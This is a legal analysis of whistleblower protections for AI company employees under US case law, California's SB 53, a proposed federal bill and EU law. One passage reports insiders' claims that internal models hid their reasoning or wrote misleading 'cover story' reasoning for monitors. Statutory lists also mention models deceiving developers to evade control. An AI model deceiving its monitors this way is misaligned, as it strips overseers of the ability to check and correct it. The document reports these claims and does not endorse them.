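Charles Matthew Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank that now trades as Axos. He reported suspected wrongdoing to his supervisor and to federal authorities. According to Orrick's *Whistleblower's Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017), he also downloaded audit findings, bank account information and wire transfer details to a personal USB drive, emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, and opened some documents on his girlfriend's computer. He sued the bank for retaliation in October 2015, and its share price fell 30.2% in a day. The bank sued him within a week, blaming his disclosures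 for hundreds of millions of dollars in lost market value, Courthouse News reported.

Erhart argued that public policy made his confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower. In February 2017 Judge Cynthia Bashant ruled on the bank's attempt to defeat that defence before trial, in the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017). She treated each recipient separately:

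- **Federal regulators.** The policy of protecting whistleblowers clearly outweighed the bank's interest in enforcing the agreement. Courthouse News quoted her reasoning that if the law lets an employee give documents to the government, the employer cannot sue him for doing so.
- **The press.** She held that "leaks to the media are not protected", as *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) recounts. If the bank could prove at trial that Erhart had passed information to reporters, which he denied, the whistleblower laws would not excuse the breach.

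Bashant also left it to a jury to decide whether taking the files had been "reasonably necessary" to support Erhart's allegations, and found that the bank had not shown that he took documents in a "vast and indiscriminate" way, according to a summary on JD Supra. The law firm Zuckerman Law notes that Erhart had sworn that every document related to a specific allegation and that he had opened each one properly in the course of his work. The employment law firm Littler says Bashant also recognised the bank's interests, including keeping customers' personal information private and discouraging staff from taking sensitive personnel documents.

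The jury eventually found for Erhart on his retaliation claims and rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims, according to Jury Verdict Alert. The jury awarded him $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court upheld both sums in February 2025, more than nine years after he sued. A pretrial ruling had already stopped him from claiming lost wages. Despite his victory, emailing strangers' social security numbers to a relative is still risky. A different jury might have decided that this was unnecessary, and the bank's customers, who had no part in the lawsuit, had interests of their own.

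Kathy Niswander had taken fewer liberties and still lost. She was an insurance claims adjuster who had joined an equal pay lawsuit against her employer, Cincinnati Insurance. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them confidential claim files that had nothing to do with pay, hoping they would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The company fired her. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled for the company and set out six factors for judging an employee who hands over confidential documents:

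1. How the employee obtained the documents.
2. To whom she gave them.
3. What they contain, including how much they need to stay confidential and how relevant they are to her complaint.
4. Why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a formal request in a lawsuit.
5. What the employer's privacy policy covers.
6. Whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaching that policy.

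Niswander had received the files through her ordinary work and had given them only to her own lawyers, which counted in her favour. Her main problem was relevance, because the files did not show that the company underpaid women. They also exposed policyholders' private information. Erhart could at least tie each document to an allegation.

The *Niswander* test comes from discrimination law, and other courts can weigh the factors differently. Daily Journal's *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take* describes two older appeals in which judges upheld orders requiring former employees to return documents. In one, the court said that "ferreting out corporate wrongdoing" did not justify breaching the agreement.

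These cases suggest that an AI researcher's legal risk depends heavily on how much she copies. Most of the six factors favour her if she copies three test reports that contradict her company's statements to a regulator and sends them to that regulator. If she downloads a whole shared drive, she must also justify taking product plans, unrelated code and perhaps a staff directory. Taking the directory would be especially hard to defend, because her colleagues' phone numbers do not help prove that the company misled anyone.

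### Why the publisher is safer

Reuters had no confidentiality agreement with Meta to breach. The First Amendment also gives publishers strong protection against liability for printing the truth.

The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2001. During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, an unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials, Gloria Bartnicki and Anthony Kane. Kane talked about going to school board members' homes "to blow off their front porches". Someone left the tape in the mailbox of the head of a local taxpayers' group, who gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host who played it on air. The union officials sued under wiretapping laws that banned disclosing illegally recorded calls.

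The court ruled by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected Vopper. He had taken no part in the recording, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a matter of public importance. The ruling did not protect whoever made the recording, and the authorities could still have prosecuted that person. A news organisation can therefore be free to publish a document even if its source broke the law by providing it.

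The Meta stories fit this reasoning well, because the safety of children who use chatbots is a matter of public concern and nothing suggests that Reuters helped anyone take the document. But several of *Bartnicki*'s limits matter for AI companies.

A reporter who breaks into a company's systems, or helps a source to do so, cannot rely on the decision. Courts have not settled how much encouragement of a source counts as taking part. The justices expressly left open whether the protection would apply to trade secrets, or to "domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern". Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote separately to stress that they thought the ruling was narrow, and they relied partly on the threat of violence in the call.

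California's highest court took up the question about trade secrets two years later in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. It held that a judge could, if the facts supported it, order a man to stop posting code that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, because the code was technical information that contributed little to public debate. The same reasoning would count against a news site that published a leading model's weights, but a site that quoted a company's policy on children would be much safer. The exception for purely private information matters if such a story includes an employee's home address, which a separate set of laws also covers.

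### Sources who talk without documents

Some insiders talk to reporters without giving them documents. On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

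OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that such debates were taking place.

The number of sources makes the story hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But some of them worked outside the two companies, and readers cannot tell how many of the sources had tested the models themselves rather than repeating what colleagues had told them. Meta's rules were much easier to verify because Reuters could quote them and ask Meta whether they were genuine.

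An employee who describes an unreleased model to a reporter without providing documents avoids the problem of having copied them, but she is probably still breaching a confidentiality agreement. In practice, she is protected because her employer does not know who she is. The danger was obvious to anyone at OpenAI because the company had dismissed three safety researchers the month before over alleged mishandling of information.

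A reporter's promise of anonymity can have legal force. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it.

### How leakers are identified

Employers looking for a leaker usually start with their own records, and some, like Boeing, monitor work computers. These records can narrow a search quickly. In 2017 The Intercept, a news site, gave US officials a copy of a secret intelligence report to check that it was genuine. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, who later went to prison, had been in email contact with the site from her desk computer.

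Responsible reporters ask a company for comment before they publish, as Horwitz did, and this can alert the company to a leak. The source is then easier to identify if few people had access to the document, as with a memo sent to five executives. Meta's rulebook probably had many readers, because it was for staff and contractors across the company's AI products.

Companies can also try to get a source's name from a journalist or an email provider, but California law makes this difficult. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court blocked Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had given websites details of an unreleased music accessory. The court extended the state's protection for journalists' sources to the websites, and held that a federal privacy law barred the email provider from handing over the messages Apple sought.

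Language models have also made it much cheaper to identify people from what they write under pseudonyms. Many insiders discuss their work this way on public forums, and their posts gradually reveal where they have studied, what they work on and what interests them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could work out who such people are. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, at a cost of between $1 and $4 each. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct.

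In a second experiment, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the matches. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1%. The researchers conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer assume that the effort needed to identify them will protect them.

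These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful leaker. The people in both experiments had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have made little effort to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The system did much worse when people revealed less. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users purely by the films they discussed in different communities, again with 99% of answers correct, it found only 2.8% of them. The researchers did not test anonymous quotations in news stories, and the one or two sentences that Axios printed from a source contain far less information than years of forum posts.

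An employer would have one advantage over the researchers because it could compare an account with its own staff list rather than with the whole internet. The system did better with fewer candidates, finding 68.3% of matches among 1,000 people and 55.2% among 89,000, both at 90% precision. But in those tests the right person was always on the list. A company cannot know whether the author of a pseudonymous post works there, and if the author does not, every name the system produces is wrong. Even at 90% precision, one in ten of the people it named would be innocent, so an employer that acted on the result alone could dismiss someone who had never leaked anything.

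## California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A law against retaliation would protect a whistleblower even after her employer identifies her, when anonymity no longer can. California enacted such a law for AI companies, SB 53, in September 2025. A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025 but has not passed.

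California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, and it adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These rules apply only to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

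The Institute for Law & AI found in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and that only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so other companies may also have qualified.

### Who may report a danger

SB 53's strongest protection belongs to covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

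- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide how many people this covers. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because part of their job is to stop people stealing the weights, while a narrow one includes only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Safety researchers like the three OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would probably be covered under most readings, and an engineer who builds ordinary products probably would not. Contractors and external evaluators are not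 covered, although companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models before release.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the duties SB 53 imposes on it, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that one of the developer's models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the billion. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

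1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes a model that might contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate accidents over several years. LawAI also points out that a cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify, however much damage it does. Bullock and Arnold imagined an employee whose company was about to release a model that would carry out cyberattacks after some coaxing. He would therefore probably have no claim under the danger clause, even if he worked on the safety team. The damage he feared, in the tens of millions of dollars, was also far too small to qualify.

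### Where the report may go

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

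Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making these reports. It could still enforce an otherwise valid clause against publicly criticising the company, so the law would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted when he refused to sign OpenAI's release.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

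An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53's ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports a sincere worry on weak evidence and the company discovers who she is, it could dismiss her without violating that ban. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, and the author is fairly easy to guess when only a few dozen people are allowed to use the channel.

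The effect of a report to the attorney general is also uncertain. LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

The burden of proof resembles the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her treatment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask a judge for an injunction, which could put her back in her job while the case continues. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. In a case as long as Erhart's, which lasted more than nine years, an injunction could be worth more to the employee than eventual damages.

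If an employee wins a retaliation suit, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. Her lawsuit is a much bigger deterrent than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is still the $10,000 set by the general whistleblower law, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

### Employees who report a broken rule

Employees outside the safety team can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general law on reporting violations. SB 53 explicitly preserves that section and adds many violations that employees can report under it, which may help more people than the danger clause does.

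Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

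In 2024 Hilton complained that an employee who saw OpenAI rush its safety tests could tell only the company. If the company's published framework now promises those tests, skipping them breaks California law, and any employee who notices can tell the attorney general. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical might also have a claim, because his company misdescribed its test results. He would have to show that he reasonably believed the false statements concerned catastrophic risk or, at a large developer, compliance with its framework.

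Outsiders will struggle to tell how often anyone used the law in its first year. A retaliation lawsuit would normally be public, but SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised summary of those reports each year.

### The September amendments

Under earlier drafts of SB 53, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified for whistleblower protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the final votes, narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

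Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, objected to making employees predict the size of a disaster, which she said would require "a crystal ball".

Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored the bill, defended the change. He said AI companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". He said his group had tried to balance that concern against protecting the public. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. His office acknowledged talking with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic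 had given "technical assistance".

Concern about trade secrets justifies little of the narrowing. The law protects only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so a product engineer who sent a secret to a newspaper would have had no protection under the broader draft either. Gandhi's better argument is that more eligible employees would mean more retaliation claims, including some bad ones. But a company can defeat a bad claim by showing that the employee had no reasonable cause for her belief.

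SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The Public Press misread the statute when it also reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the law do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they can report. When the reporters asked Wiener whether employees could report before anyone suffered harm, he correctly replied, "I think it would be before or after." But he was wrong to suggest that California was the first to protect reports of dangers that break no law, because laws on aviation and railways had done so for years.

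### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Chris Coons, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue and would apply to almost any employer in commerce, so it could protect a hospital worker who reports a dangerous diagnostic model.

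The federal bill would protect workers who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak protection against espionage was a report of this last kind. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true.

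The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Federal civil servants have worked under the same danger standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature.

Reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to address the problem. The list again omits journalists and external evaluators. Evaluators' own staff would also gain little protection because they work for the evaluator, not the developer. If a developer cut off the evaluator's access after a critical report, it would usually not be retaliating against its own workers.

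A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $900,000 in back pay, before interest.

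The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act allows a whistleblower up to six years to sue, but she must first complain to the Department of Labor. The procedure the bill borrows from aviation law normally gives her only 90 days to do so.

Under the federal bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the worker into arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually out of public view. SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, and states have little power to do so because federal arbitration law generally overrides state bans.

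AIWI, which supports the federal bill but wants it strengthened, notes that the bill covers former employees and contractors but goes no further. Its coverage is still much wider than SB 53's.

### An engineer reports a risk to ten people

Suppose an engineer outside the safety team at a large frontier developer adapts a model to control a household robot. Her tests show that the robot sometimes ignores its stop button, and she estimates that it will seriously injure about ten people in its first year on sale. No product-safety rule covers the fault. Her managers read the results and decide to launch on time. She sends the results confidentially to California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

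She would probably lose under SB 53's danger clause because her job does not involve critical safety incidents. The claim would fail even if she worked on the safety team. A robot that ignores its stop button might well be evading its user's control, but she would need to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, and the ten injuries here would happen in ten different homes.

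Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect an employee who reported a dangerous robot only if she reasonably believed the company had broken a rule, for example by skipping a stop-button test it had promised in its safety framework. But SB 53 only requires these frameworks to address catastrophic risks, so a company could fully comply with its framework and still sell a robot that injures ten people.

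Under S. 1792 she would have a good case. Her job title would not matter, and the attorney general is a law enforcement agency. A known fault that will probably injure ten people seems substantial and specific, though the bill defines neither word. Her managers launched anyway, which gave her good reason to believe they had failed to respond appropriately.

That last element could be a problem for an employee who reported sooner. If she had emailed the attorney general on the afternoon of the test, before any manager had seen the results, the company might not yet have failed to respond. The same problem arises when an employee first warns her supervisor. A court might read the bill broadly to avoid punishing people for early warnings, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

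### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law would already protect the engineer if she worked there. It covers employees, including contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Before going to a public agency, an employee must normally try to tell a supervisor, and the engineer's managers had already read her results. The employee must also normally give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. There are exceptions to both requirements for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

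New York relied on this existing protection when it enacted its own law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The Public Press reports that the industry had lobbied New York to copy SB 53.

In Illinois, the engineer would need only a good-faith belief in the danger. That may be easier to prove than a reasonable belief, because a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

These statutes apply to every industry in two large states, which weakens the argument that a danger standard without a death threshold would be unworkable. But most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where the same engineer would have to rely on SB 53 and section 1102.5.

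### Where the federal proposals stood in December 2026

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so supporters of other measures try to attach them to it. In November, for example, banks and utilities wanted to use it to renew a law on sharing cyber threat information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covered both.

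The defence bill was not yet law on December 8, the date on the text of the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The amendment can take effect only if the version that becomes law includes it. S. 1792 itself will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, would add protections for whistleblowers but would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues consider its whistleblower provisions progress, but they have more reservations about them than about Grassley's bill.

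Pre-emption could take protection away from employees even if it left California's whistleblower rules in place. If Congress suspended the duty to follow a safety framework, an employee who reported that her company had ignored its framework might no longer be reporting a violation, which section 1102.5 requires for protection. A federal danger standard would restore some of that protection, but only if Congress passed it in the same law. S. 1792 contains no clause that overrides state law.

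In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress before the November midterms concerned electricity costs. After the Democrats' gains in those elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected differing state laws to continue but thought a federal standard might now be possible.

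### Thirty whistleblowers and the case for paying them

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked to other industries for evidence of what makes people come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. For each one, the researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed.

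Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, for example, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved it. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Four people received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. This supports letting employees go to an agency without first completing an internal process, as SB 53 does and S. 1792 would.

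At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Money motivated eight, although only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for people's tendency to describe their own motives kindly.

The researchers acknowledge serious weaknesses in the sample, which is small, mostly American, and made up of famous people whose reports had some success. It leaves out workers who stayed silent or whom everyone ignored. Retaliation can make a case famous, so 57–67% is not a reliable estimate of an AI employee's own risk of retaliation. Only four people sought anonymity, probably in part because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become well known. The results are more useful for showing the pressures people face than for measuring how common those pressures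 are.

Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that accepts anonymous tips and helps people work out whether they have reasonable grounds to report. An employee trying to judge whether a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 would need that help. They also recommend financial rewards. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose tips lead to successful cases, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because a whistleblower may give up an unusually lucrative career.

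Their evidence for rewarding whistleblowers comes mostly from outside the 30 cases. A review of experiments found that payment makes people more likely to report, as economic models predict. The SEC's whistleblower programme had also led to more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023.

Rewards may attract false tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that bad tips do little harm if officials reject them, because companies still gain by obeying the law as long as only true reports lead to punishment. Screening out bad tips requires enough staff, and critics say the SEC's office, with 30 to 50 employees, has too few. An AI office would also need people who could tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one.

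Payment might also weaken moral motives, which nearly all the whistleblowers in the sample had. The experiments found mixed results on this. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks, but they warn that very large rewards could make companies resist other regulation, such as outside audits. They also suggest that auditors might not need the same payments as other whistleblowers, because they already have a duty to find wrongdoing.

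Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers rewards, and paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty would work poorly under both. The largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be $300,000, much less than the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. A danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, so the engineer who warned about the household robot would receive nothing.

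## European and British whistleblower law as applied to AI companies

The engineer who warned that a household robot would injure about ten people would have a much stronger case in France or Britain than in California. European Union law bans companies from selling unsafe consumer products, so her report would describe a breach of law. British law would protect her for reporting that even one person's health or safety was likely to be endangered.

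The main EU law on whistleblowing is Directive (EU) 2019/1937, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws to implement it. An employee in Paris therefore sues under French law, which must give her at least the protection set out in the Directive.

### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed consultants, shareholders, board members, trainees and volunteers. It also covers people who have left the company or who noticed the problem while applying for a job there, and the reporting person's colleagues and relatives if they might suffer at work because of the report.

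The Directive protects external evaluators better than SB 53 or the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which would include a tester at a firm that a developer has hired to examine a model. It counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and its protection can extend to the person's employer. A developer that ended an evaluation firm's contract because a tester had reported a breach could therefore have to defend that decision in court.

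The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the fields that the Directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health, privacy or network security. "Breach" includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, and breaches that have not yet happened but very likely will. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true when she reports it, but she keeps her protection if it turns out to be false.

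Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Each member state must also designate public authorities to receive reports. These authorities have the same deadlines but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. An employee may report to an authority without telling her company first.

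### When an employee may go public

Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, Article 15 of the Directive protects some disclosures to the public. One way to qualify is to report to an authority first, with or without an earlier internal report, and go public only if nobody takes appropriate action within the deadline. The Boeing auditors would not have met this condition, because they went from their managers to a newspaper without reporting to an authority.

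An employee can skip the authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- Reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.
- An authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because it is colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence.

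The "Right to Warn" letter did not specify who decides when other processes have failed, whereas the Directive sets a deadline and leaves disputes to a court. The court must still decide what counts as "appropriate" action, and an authority that investigates a model for three months and then accepts the company's explanation may well have met that standard.

The exception for danger partly suits AI, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. But a researcher who expects a disaster in five years would struggle to call it imminent. She would have to argue that the danger is already "manifest", which will be hard if her colleagues disagree about it.

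### Proof and immunity

An employee who sues under the Directive's rules has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would also need evidence connecting the report to the harm. If the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had worked in Paris, and her objection to the product launch had described a breach of EU law, she would have benefited from the Directive's presumption, and OpenAI would have had to prove the misconduct it alleged.

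Under Article 21, a whistleblower who had reasonable grounds to believe that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is also not liable for breach of confidence, defamation, copyright infringement, breach of data protection rules or disclosure of trade secrets. This protection is much broader than the American immunity for trade secrets in section 1833(b), and it also covers public disclosures that Article 15 allows.

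The immunity does not cover someone who obtains the information by committing a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account. It also does not override the rules on legal and medical confidentiality or on classified information, which could matter at an AI company with military customers. It covers only what was necessary to reveal the breach. A researcher who sends an authority three test reports is probably safe, but if she attaches the staff directory, she could still face claims under data protection law.

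No contract can waive these rights, including an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration. If OpenAI had used its exit agreement in Paris, it could not have enforced the agreement against someone reporting a breach. The Directive does not override a ban on ordinary criticism, because it protects information about breaches, not opinions about a company.

### How the AI Act came under the Directive

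The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024, so the Directive's original list of laws did not include it. Article 87 of the Act therefore states that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the general starting date set by the AI Act's final provisions. Those provisions list the chapters that start earlier or later, and Article 87 is in none of them. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendments did not change Article 87 or the general starting date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which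 keeps that date. The law firm Steptoe reads the amendments the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

The postponement still affects whistleblowers indirectly. The high-risk rules do not apply to recruitment software until December 2027, so an employee who reports before then that her firm's software fails them may not be reporting a breach of the AI Act.

Staff at the leading developers are in a better position, because the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Companies with the most powerful of these models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Bullock and Arnold's imaginary employee, who reported a poorly safeguarded model that could carry out cyberattacks, probably had no claim under American law, but in Paris he could argue that the company had breached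 the AI Act by failing to reduce a systemic risk. It is less clear how far these duties apply to models used only inside a company, and many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees whose fears Axios reported in November 2026 were concerned about unreleased models.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. Without giving their names, they can report in any official EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions.

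The office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since the July amendments it has also supervised most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include a developer's chatbot. Systems built into products such as machinery are mostly supervised by national authorities, so the robot engineer would probably have to report to one of them.

AIWI advised on the drafting of the channel's policies and gives more detail in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back within three months, or six at most. AIWI thought these commitments were strong for an EU body but noted that it could not verify them in practice.

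For the tool's first eight months, confidentiality was often a whistleblower's only protection. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission acknowledged that the Directive would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026. AIWI argued that the Directive already applied because the Act was a product safety law, but an employee relying on that argument would have taken a considerable risk. Since August, a report to the office has had the same protection as a report to a national authority.

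Someone in California can also use the tool, but AIWI points out that EU law will not protect her from retaliation. American law may not help her much either. SB 53's list of recipients does not include the AI Office, and section 1833(b) covers disclosures to American officials, so she could be liable for sending the AI Office a trade secret.

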